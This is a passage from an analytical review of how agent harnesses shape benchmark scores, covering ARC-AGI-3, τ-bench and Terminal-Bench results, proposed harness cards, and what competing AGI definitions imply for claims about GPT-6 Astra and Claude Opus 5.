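where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\phi_h$ is the harness's contribution and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. A method of this kind can use leaderboards on which most pairs are missing, as long as the pairs overlap enough. It also deals with a problem of percentage scores. A harness that adds 1 to the sum in the exponent would raise one model from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%. On the percentage scale this looks like an interaction, although the harness helps both models equally on the scale of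 the formula. But if the two abilities simply add up, as they do here, the formula has no place for a model that works unusually well in one harness.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the leaderboard analysis by Ge and others agrees with them in general terms about the importance of harnesses.

### When the harness makes the decisions

A harness can hide differences between models by doing the hard part of the task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from their own benchmark. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading rows. In the original harness, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored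 96.8.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then ran seven models on one of the tasks, five times each. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical files with every record correct. When the models had to make the decisions themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.40 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

The original harness was locked and was the same for every model, but it left the models nothing to do that could distinguish them. A locked harness therefore has to let the model control whatever the benchmark is supposed to measure.

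But moving work from the harness to the model can also add a test of a different skill. Llama retrieved most of the rows when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the file itself. Its score of zero mostly reflects trouble submitting the records, so it doesn't show that Llama can't cope with an unreliable data service.

The benchmark's scoring had a separate fault. It checked the form of the submission but not the records in it, so a set of invented records got the same 0.987 as the correct ones. Changing only the harness would have produced different scores, but some of them would have been wrong.

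### When the agent doesn't deliver an answer

The choice of harness often affects whether an agent submits an answer more than how well it does the work. Wang and colleagues compared answer rates with scores on the questions that agents answered in every harness. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on those shared questions differed between harnesses by 2 to 6 points out of 100. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points.

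*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* found a similar pattern with small models. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, yet 85 of those ended normally. A tester who counted a normal ending as success would have credited those 85 runs with work that was missing. One Mingbird rule stopped the smallest model from repeating the same action, and removing that rule cut the model's average score by 0.41 out of 1.

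Larger models can also struggle with a harness's rules. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a special command. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B found the tools but tried to call them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. The model still got the same score, but it used three times as many tokens. In a commercial-style harness called Hermes, turning off tool search raised the same model's success rate on twelve browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

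The cause of a low score isn't always visible in how a run ends. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days. Every Codex run ended normally and produced something the evaluator could score. In 7% of the Codex runs, an audit found replies in which the model reasoned about its next action but never took it. Those runs scored almost as well as the others, so such replies can't explain the 58-point gap.

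### When lost information can't be observed again

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tests when dropping old messages does harm. The model saw a fact early in a task and was asked for it much later, with ten possible answers. The model could look the fact up again in one version of the task but not in another.

With the full history, GPT-6 Luna answered correctly in all 200 episodes of each version. With a harness that dropped old messages, it still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up. If it couldn't, it succeeded in only 15 of 200 episodes, about what guessing would achieve. A small Claude model showed the same contrast, with 200 successes and none. (It scored zero because it declined to guess.)

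Lencevicius registered the prediction before the experiment, and the effect is far too large to be chance. The tasks were artificial, but the result helps explain why forgetting might only slow down a coding agent, which can usually reopen a file, but ruin an agent that has to remember what a customer said an hour ago and may have no way to recover it.

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can often test a rule again, but each test uses up actions, which lowers the score. Lencevicius also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games to find out which memory features matter. The gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter was 63 points. Replacing deleted messages with summaries, while still inviting the model to write notes, closed 86% of the gap without passing back any private reasoning. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and passing back the reasoning closed the rest. These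 results are new evidence because OpenAI had measured summaries and retained reasoning only together, but they come from one run per game and setup. They suggest that good notes and retained reasoning can partly replace each other.

### The harness card

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a *harness card*, a short description of the software under seven headings. They fill one in for their own full harness:

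| Heading | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|
| Execution | At most 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Only relevant tools, with short descriptions and structured error messages |
| Context | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of the five most relevant ones |
| Scheduling | Three attempts after a failure, return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Full logs, ten saved states |
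| Verification | Self-checks, validation of output, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Only actions on an approved list |

The card takes little work and would settle some arguments quickly. For example, it would supply the harness labels missing from ARC Prize's summary list. It would also help other researchers repeat a test, although for a closed product they would have to trust the vendor's description.

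However, a card doesn't show how many points a feature is worth. If two cards differ in five entries, only further runs can show which entries caused a gap in scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend switching one feature on or off at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with three features. Turning off summaries in Wang and colleagues' harness lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success on browser tasks from 44% to about 5%. Turning off the harness's written plan had no clear effect on the same tasks.

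The proposed card also has no entry for which decisions the model makes and which the harness makes for it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues have their own card that covers this. They count a score as evidence about the model only if the model made the decisions the benchmark claims to test and the scoring checks whether the work is correct. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, meets the scoring condition. But it comes with four harnesses, and switching between them moved one model's score by up to 27 points in a small trial with 15 tasks per model-harness pair. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the trial can't show which harness is better. On their card, τ-bench scores count as evidence about the model and harness together.

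## Whether gains from a harness carry over to new tasks

ARC Prize's program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it would have no moves to play on a game that nobody had recorded. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO, using Claude Opus 5, also scored 100% on those games. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a system worked out the games or was given the solutions. A practical way to find out is to test the system on tasks its builders have never seen.

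### The Duke harness on unseen games

Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers couldn't yet access. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for a harness from Duke University, which lets a model search its past moves with Python code. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

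ARC Prize concludes that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games, so the 97.1% seems to be a gain on an unseen game. The two results show that a gain can carry over to a new game but doesn't always. They don't show how often it does, because ARC Prize chose them to illustrate the extremes and gives no average for the unseen games.

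The failure on BP35 may also have little to do with the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in four setups, and it never scored above 8.8% on BP35. A better record of past moves won't help much if the model can't work out the rules from it. TR87 seems unusually sensitive to the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same study, scored from 0% to 100% on it, depending on the setup.

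### Three kinds of help and a test

Some harnesses contain knowledge of the task, such as a recorded solution, a manual for the game or advice on how to explore it. The score then partly measures what the designers knew. The more specific this knowledge is, the less it will help on other tasks.

Other help is general bookkeeping, such as keeping a log, retrying a failed call or summarising a long history, which the harness does in the same way for every task. Like retained reasoning, this bookkeeping contains no part of a solution, so it is compatible with a claim of generality. It may add nothing on short tasks with little to remember.

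A harness can also let the model make its own tools, usually by giving it somewhere to write and run code. The ability to make tools then has to carry over to new tasks. A solver for one maze may be useless in the next game, but this doesn't count against the model's generality if it can write another solver there.

Real harnesses often mix these kinds of help. WorldModeler, a harness for GPT-5.5, lets the model write code, but its prompt also has about 600 lines of instructions for building and updating a simulator of the game. We can't tell from reading the prompt how much of the gain depends on those instructions.

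A tester can measure this by freezing the harness and running the same model with and without it, both on the tasks its makers used and on tasks they never saw. With $f(m,h)$ as before and $h_0$ as the harness used for comparison, the gain on a set of tasks is

$$\Delta=f(m,h)-f(m,h_0).$$

The difference between the gains on old and new tasks is

$$G=\Delta_{\text{old}}-\Delta_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 20% on both the old and the new games in the comparison harness. The replay program would score 100% on the old games and 0% on the new ones, so its gains would be 80 and −20 points, and $G$ would be 100. $G$ would be zero for a log that raised both scores to 40%, but also for a harness that raised neither, so the tester has to report the gain on new tasks as well.

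The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester needs a comparison run on them. The tester should freeze everything that people or the model wrote beforehand, but let the model write new tools during each task. The new tasks should also match the claim. Success on unseen puzzle games shows that a harness works for puzzle games, so a claim about general capability needs tests on other kinds of work too.

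### Plans that someone wrote for each task

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, isolated the effect of task knowledge. They used retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent handles orders, returns and payments. In one condition, the agent received a plan that a person had written for that task. In the other, it received the same number of words from the shop's policy in random order, as a control, because extra text could change a model's behaviour regardless of its content.

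The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4) across 265 matched pairs of runs from four models and 23 tasks. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. The interval extends below zero if either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen Turbo is left out, so the evidence for a gain depends on which models are included. There is also no record of what the plans' author knew when writing them, and an author who had seen the correct actions could have put part of the answer into a plan.

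This harness can't carry its gain over to a new task, because it looks up each plan in a file and someone has to add the new entry first. Having the model write its own plans would avoid this problem, but the results were mixed. Qwen Turbo succeeded 17 points more often with its own plans than with the shuffled text. The other three models did slightly worse with their own plans than with the prewritten ones, though chance could explain the differences.

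The same experiments included a more general kind of help, in which the model reviewed the end of the conversation after a run and could reject the result as incomplete. This check can't raise the success rate, because the work is already over, but it can stop the system from accepting a failure as finished. On the retail tasks, it rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. On a smaller set of airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones. The check caught failures just as often in the second type of business. It may also reject correct results more often there, though 17 results are too few to be sure.

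### A complete log that the model can search

The Duke researchers later developed their approach into a harness that relies mainly on keeping records. It adds every action and every resulting board to a text file, which can grow to more than 320,000 lines (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). The model searches the file with ordinary coding tools, and the prompt is only about 30 lines long.

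Fox and colleagues compared this harness with the same coding agent without the log. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 points across three models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2% with the log, while WorldModeler reached 45.1% with the same model. The log's gain over the plain coding agent was therefore about four fifths of WorldModeler's. This comparison is rough because WorldModeler also sends the model images and was run only once per game.

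The log is a general record, and it helped little unless the model could write programs to analyse it. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for text, and 38.3% once it could run Python. Adding tools for writing and editing files raised the score to 41.2%.

In m0r0, a maze-like game in which the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 wrote its own model of the rules and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. On games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, it did well with or without the log.

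These results aren't a clean test of transfer, because all the games were public and the team had worked on the benchmark since before its launch. The team's experiment with NetHack is closer to one. NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. Each agent played five games in a row, and the log carried over from one to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. For agents running GPT-5.6, the best score in five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For agents running Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%.

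The same idea therefore helped in a very different game. But all five games in a series used the same random seed, the number NetHack uses to generate its dungeon, so some of the gain could come from remembering that dungeon rather than learning to play better. In the first game, when there were no earlier games to search, the log helped only modestly. Using a new dungeon for each game in a series would separate the two explanations.

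ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and found that it made a different set of tools for each game. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote solvers and a program called `sync_state.py` that compared its predictions with what happened. On more complicated games, it built small software libraries. Although each program was specific to one game, Astra was clearly able to write such programs for more than one game.

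However, ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so we can't tell how much the tools helped. Astra came close to 100% with its provider's memory features alone, so it may not have needed the tools.

### Letting models revise their harnesses

In *harness evolution*, a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness, usually over several rounds, so no engineer has to diagnose each failure. But the model can tailor the harness too closely to familiar tasks, just as an engineer can.

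Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used 45 tasks to revise the harness, 10 to choose the best version, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average success rate of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each model attempted every task twice, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt in 68. The test showed no sign of a large improvement, though it could have missed a small one.

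Even on the tasks used for revision, part of the apparent gain came from having more attempts. The models solved an average of 79.0% of all 89 tasks at least once over five rounds of revision, compared with 82.0% over five independent attempts in the original harness. Any study that credits a gain to revising the harness therefore needs to compare it with the same number of attempts in the original harness.

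The results were much better when a model could revise its harness while playing a single ARC-AGI-3 game. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from a version of VISTA, a harness for these games, and allowed up to 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

| What the model could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
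| Memory, skills, tools and other parts of the harness | 77.5% | 38.2% |

The models wrote tools for comparing frames, linking game states and marking routes. This is good evidence that they could learn about a game and use what they learned to play it differently. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test the revised harness from one game on another without further changes, so the gains don't show that the models had discovered a better general harness.

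Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, come closest to the transfer test. They had models write complete ARC-AGI-3 harnesses without human help, starting from documentation and a few basic programs. The models worked in OpenCode, a general coding harness that stayed the same throughout. In each of two rounds, each model played five development games through its own harness, studied the results and revised the code. Lehmann and Vahdati scored every version on those five games and on 20 other public games, from which the models got no feedback.

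They tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. They made three independent attempts in each of the nine conditions, producing 27 series of harnesses.

| | Five development games | Twenty other games |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| After two revisions | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Gain in points | 8.4 | 2.8 |

The first versions did about equally well on both sets, and the difference appeared after the revisions. In the notation above, $G$ was 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 9.8. The interval for the gain on the other games was −1.4 to 7.4, so the average benefit could be zero or moderately large. Scores rose in 15 series and fell in 12. A tester who looked only at the development games would have judged the revisions to be three times as useful as they were on the other games.

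A reasonable change to a harness can make it perform worse. For one of GPT-5.6 Sol's harnesses, the instructions were to get high scores at low cost. The revisions cut the cost from about $31 to $7 per game, but they also cut the score on the other games from 44% to 22%. In another series, a single revision raised Sol's score from 29% to 54% at almost the same cost.

The models could have kept an earlier version but never did, and every revision changed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing the version with the best development score would have raised the average gain on the other games from 2.8 to 4.5 points. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new runs. The larger gain suggests, though, that the models' tendency to replace a working harness was part of the problem.

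The final harnesses that Astra wrote scored between 92.6% and 97.6% on the 20 other games. These scores may overstate how well the harnesses transfer, because the games had been public for months before Astra's release and may have been in its training data. Lehmann and Vahdati acknowledge that only private games could settle this. Astra also does at least as well in a simple harness that keeps its reasoning, so the harnesses it wrote may contribute little to its high scores.

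### The claims that Opus 5 cleared the benchmark

ARC Prize's official score for Claude Opus 5 is 30.16%. NVIDIA and Strands Agents have each reported far higher scores with their own software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, describes its result in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

| | NVIDIA's AVO | Strands |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 100.00% | 99.95% |
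| Games | The 25 public games | 25 games, almost certainly the public set |
| Who checked | NVIDIA's own run, using the official scorecard | The company's own run, with no outside checker named |
| General part | A coding agent first used to speed up GPU programs | A toolkit for production agents |
| Part for ARC-AGI-3 | A game interface partly modelled on VISTA | A game runner and tools based on PRO-LONG |

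Neither score is directly comparable with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games and a plain harness. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, scored 44.3% on the public games in ordinary Claude Code. An older model in a standard product had therefore already scored higher than Opus 5's official result, so probably neither company's harness accounts for the whole 70-point gain.

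NVIDIA acknowledges most of this in its post, stating that the result doesn't cover the private sets and that the comparison with the official score doesn't measure AVO's contribution. Yet it claims in the subtitle that AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%".

NVIDIA has some evidence that AVO is general. In earlier work, the same agent spent seven days improving programs for GPUs, and some of those programs ran up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Few harnesses have worked in two such different fields. But engineers had to build a new interface for the games, and NVIDIA reports no run of the same model in a simpler harness on either task. Without that comparison, we can't calculate AVO's gain in either field or tell whether a gain carried over.

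Strands calls its software "the same minimal harness that developers ship to production every day", but the code in its post shows a more specific setup, with PRO-LONG's tools and a log of the game. This is a fairly mild objection, since keeping a log is a general technique. Strands also reports that Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game, which suggests that much of the result came from the model rather than the harness.

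If both accounts are accurate, these systems are very different from a program that replays human moves. Their results would show that Opus 5 can solve the public games with memory and tools, but not that it would do as well on games the engineers hadn't been able to study. Because Strands has published its code, an outsider could run it unchanged with Opus 5 on the private games. The outsider should also run Opus 5 on those games in a basic coding agent, to measure how much the harness adds.

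### Credit for a harness that a model wrote

If Astra writes a maze solver halfway through a game, we have good reason to credit Astra with the result. No engineer prepared the solver, and Astra had to discover the rules before coding them. We would say that a person who did this had solved the maze. Crediting Astra is also consistent with Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation.

The answer is less clear when the model writes the harness before the game begins. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the harnesses Opus 5 wrote called the model only 14 to 18 times per game and relied mainly on code written beforehand. Opus 5 wrote that code, but by the second revision it had studied two rounds of play on five other games. The score counts only the actions in the current game. If general intelligence means learning from little experience, as Chollet argues, the score should also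 account for the earlier practice.

A tester could count tools that a model makes during a task as part of its performance, and tools it made earlier as preparation. The earlier tools can still be evidence of general capability if they help on unfamiliar tasks, but the tester should report how much practice went into them. In both cases, some credit belongs to the software that let the model write and run code.

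A single score for a self-built harness also combines two abilities, building the harness and playing through it. Lehmann and Vahdati separated them in some cases by swapping harnesses between models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna still scored poorly in harnesses written by Sol, so their weakness was at least partly in playing. Sol scored close to zero in harnesses written by Claude Sonnet 5, although it did much better in its own. Sonnet's harnesses were therefore bad enough to make a stronger player fail, so we can learn little from Sonnet's own low scores about how well it could play in a good harness.

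## What each choice implies for a claim of AGI

Most definitions of AGI apply to "a system", which can mean a network with a single prompt, a finished product or a whole set of models. Someone who wants to announce AGI can therefore choose which of these to judge after seeing the results. The definitions contain clues about what they cover, but the clues point to different objects.

### What the definitions measure

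ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system could meet this definition using general memory and tools, but not if an engineer has to prepare it for each new skill.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, this could mean either that each system must outperform humans at most kinds of work, or that many specialised systems must do so between them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, misstates the definition as covering all economically valuable work, which would be a much higher bar. OpenAI now puts less weight on AGI in its published principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

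Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. It defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and an "Expert" system matches the 90th (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). The ratings depend only on results, not on the process behind them (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026), so the framework seems to allow outside memory and tools. Physical abilities add to generality but aren't required.

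Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about what to test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework. They want testers to "evaluate the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules", because companies often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as learning, attention and social cognition, and compare an AI with a representative sample of adults on each.

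They admit that a better harness will then make a model seem more intelligent, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They would give human participants the same tools and consider for each test whether a tool would spoil it, as a search engine would spoil a test of memory for historical events. They don't mind how a system stores its memories, so a notes file could count as memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't accept that.

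The forecasting site Metaculus needs criteria clear enough to settle predictions. An older copy of its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires "a single unified software system" that can pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on SAT maths and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as unified, the system must be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, and it must not be "cobbled together" from specialised parts for the separate tests. Andy Matuschak's notes quote nearly the same clause from a version of the question with stronger criteria.

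Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, distinguishes a system's cognitive endowment from what it can reliably do in open-ended use. He thinks Hendrycks and colleagues measure cognitive endowment. His own scale covers reliable use, with ten scores for abilities such as memory, tool use, revising itself and coordinating several agents. To count as "Full AGI", a system must match human professionals across all families of tasks, keep working with "zero human patches" while the software around it changes, and find and install at least one useful new kind of tool.

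| Definition | Object | Outside memory and tools | One harness for all tasks? | Whose effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | A system | Allowed if general | In effect, yes | The system's own, not preparation for particular tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | One or more systems | Not mentioned | Not required | Not mentioned, though the systems must be highly autonomous |
| *Levels of AGI* | An AI system | Apparently allowed | Yes, if a new harness makes a new system | Not mentioned |
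| Burnell and colleagues | The whole system | Built-in ones, if people get the same | Apparently, as each system has one profile | Not mentioned, though private tests limit preparation |
| Metaculus | A single unified system | Not mentioned | Yes | Training may include fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Chojecki | An agent in use | Required | No, but the agent must make the changes | Mainly the agent's own |

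Because of the gaps in the table, two people can apply the same definition and disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify the humans, the tasks, or how much access and effort each side of the comparison gets.

### Astra under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because many people have tested it. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than the human baseline when its harness kept its reasoning, but did much worse when the harness kept only its visible notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists other OpenAI results, including 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench's office workflows. Astra's weights presumably stay fixed between sessions, like those of other current models.

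These facts don't settle whether Astra meets ARC Prize's definition. Astra learned one kind of skill efficiently, but the definition covers every skill a person can learn. The definition doesn't require a high score in the Standard harness, so Astra's lower score there doesn't rule Astra out.

OpenAI's charter doesn't give a clear answer either. Without a human score on the office workflows, we can't tell whether people would do better than 41.4%. Live Science also reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. That ranking compares Astra with other models, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

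*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives a *Levels of AGI* rating only for systems from around 2024, which reached the lowest level, "Emerging". Astra may be well above that, but a tester would have to compare it with skilled adults on an agreed range of tasks to find out. Burnell and colleagues couldn't complete a profile of Astra with existing benchmarks, which have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

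Astra may come closest to AGI under the old Metaculus criteria. SAT maths should be easy for a system that solves research problems, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data. Astra would also have to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus would accept the developers' confident, credible statement that a system meets the criteria, unless someone disputed it. Chojecki's scale requires much more evidence, including evidence of memory over at least 30 days and of continued improvement without human repairs.

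The choice of what to test matters under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a model with fixed weights can't score above 90% unless its memory features count.

So naming the harness wouldn't settle most of these verdicts, because testers would still need evidence about other tasks, comparisons with people or performance over time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found a similar pattern with evidence from 2024 and 2025. It examined the claim that AI had reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five kinds of definition, only one, based on task performance, supported the claim. But a single author chose and scored the definitions, so another person might reach different verdicts.

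### The claims of September 2026

At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was his personal view, and he left users to decide for themselves. OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, according to Android Authority. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

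TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of Astra's 99.9% score. But in Forlini's account, Brockman connected the AGI era with computer use, in which Astra operates software much as a person would. A harness has to show the model the screen and carry out its clicks, so this claim is about an agent, and not the same agent that played ARC-AGI-3. Brockman also said that AGI had come piece by piece, not in the single moment he once expected.

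Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." His full post, printed in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentions how many Nvidia chips OpenAI used for training but doesn't define AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

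Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* describes an interview in which he suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company for a while, but doubted that many agents together could build another Nvidia. A person could accept his earlier claim about agents and reject the September claim about Astra, or the reverse.

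ARC Prize did not accept that its benchmark had shown AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning with Astra's results. Its president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra the best model it had ever tested.

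After the launch, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research and advisory firm Forrester. Forrester agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing but thinks AGI has arrived anyway, in a barely competent form. It accuses independent critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

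### Which disagreements remain

Once people say which agent they mean, they have no reason to argue over whether Astra "really" scored 62.7% or 99.9%. TNW's complaint that OpenAI sells a model and not the system that earned the higher score becomes a factual question about what each customer gets. Brockman and Knoop may also disagree less than the headlines suggest. Brockman was guessing how people will describe this period in a few years, while Knoop was describing the evidence available at the time.

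Forrester and Marcus would still disagree, because they dispute how capable an AGI has to be. Whether a system is capable enough depends partly on the comparison group. A system could beat the median adult on a test of medical reasoning but do worse than the median doctor, so it could do well by Burnell and colleagues' standard and badly by the one in *Levels of AGI*.

Reliability is also in dispute. If an agent has a probability $p$ of getting each step right and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing $n$ independent steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform people, but doesn't specify whether a system that is usually faster and better still qualifies if it fails badly more often than people do. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from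 92% for its predecessor, according to Live Science. That is a large improvement, but a 51% rate is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

A better harness also cannot turn ARC-AGI-3 into a test of open-ended work. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. For example, a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and when to give up on it, and a perfect score on the games is only indirect evidence of that ability.

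Learning over months is harder still to judge at a launch. Chojecki proposes measuring how well a system performs after a delay of $\Delta$ days and fitting the curve

$$q(\Delta)=q_0e^{-\lambda\Delta},$$

where $q_0$ is its initial performance and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. If performance halves every 30 days, only an eighth remains after 90. The test works equally well for an agent with notes and a network that updates its weights, so it avoids the argument over whose memory it is. But it takes 90 days, and on launch day nobody outside OpenAI could have had 90 days of results for Astra. Burnell and colleagues also think that a robust AI should keep learning and retain what it learns.

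### A product that sends each task to a specialist

Suppose a company sells an assistant that passes each request to one of 50 specialised models. No model does well outside its own field, but the customer sees a single assistant that does everything. Now suppose that another company has one model that succeeds in all 50 fields, but its engineers have to write a new harness for each. The definitions give these verdicts:

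| Definition | 50 specialised models | One model, 50 human-written harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Not AGI if each new skill needs a new specialist | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI if it outperforms people at most work | AGI only if several systems can count together |
| *Levels of AGI* | Can be AGI | 50 separate narrow systems |
| Burnell and colleagues | Can do well in all ten faculties | 50 separate profiles |
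| Metaculus | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Chojecki | Only if the specialists work together and the system can extend itself | Not AGI |

Burnell and colleagues don't object to specialised parts, since the human brain has them too. But two of the faculties they describe, problem solving and social cognition, require several abilities at once. An assistant that sends each task to a single specialist could do badly on these, even if it has a good specialist for every separate ability.

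The Metaculus criteria exclude the assistant because its developers assembled it from specialised parts. Under the criteria, the ability to explain an answer also counts as a sign that a system is unified, but this could mislead a tester. The assistant's language model can explain a solution fluently if it receives a full log from the mathematics model, even if it can't solve the problem itself.

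Chojecki prefers groups of agents to a single one, but his formula has an odd result. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the coordination score for a task is

$$s=\max\left(0,\ \frac{C_{\text{team}}-C_{\text{single}}}{1-C_{\text{single}}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1. If the specialists never work together, the team adds nothing and $s$ is zero. The overall index is a geometric mean, so it falls to zero as well. But the same thing happens to a single agent that does nearly perfect work alone, because a team can't improve on it. The scale would therefore deny AGI status to an ideal generalist, which looks like a mistake.

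Under ARC Prize's definition, the assistant's success in its 50 fields matters less than how it performs in a new one. If it fails until the company trains another specialist, the company's engineers are responsible for much of the learning. If one of its models can learn the new field alone, the assistant has a much better claim to AGI. Either way, the company shouldn't say that "the model" is AGI, since the assistant relies on more than one model.

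### A model that needs a new harness for every field

Under *Levels of AGI*, the rating applies to a system, and each harness makes a different system, even though the company with one model might argue that the intelligence must be in the model because its weights are the same everywhere. The framework also has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five levels instead. On a graded scale, a model that needs little adjustment between fields could rank above one that needs a complete rewrite.

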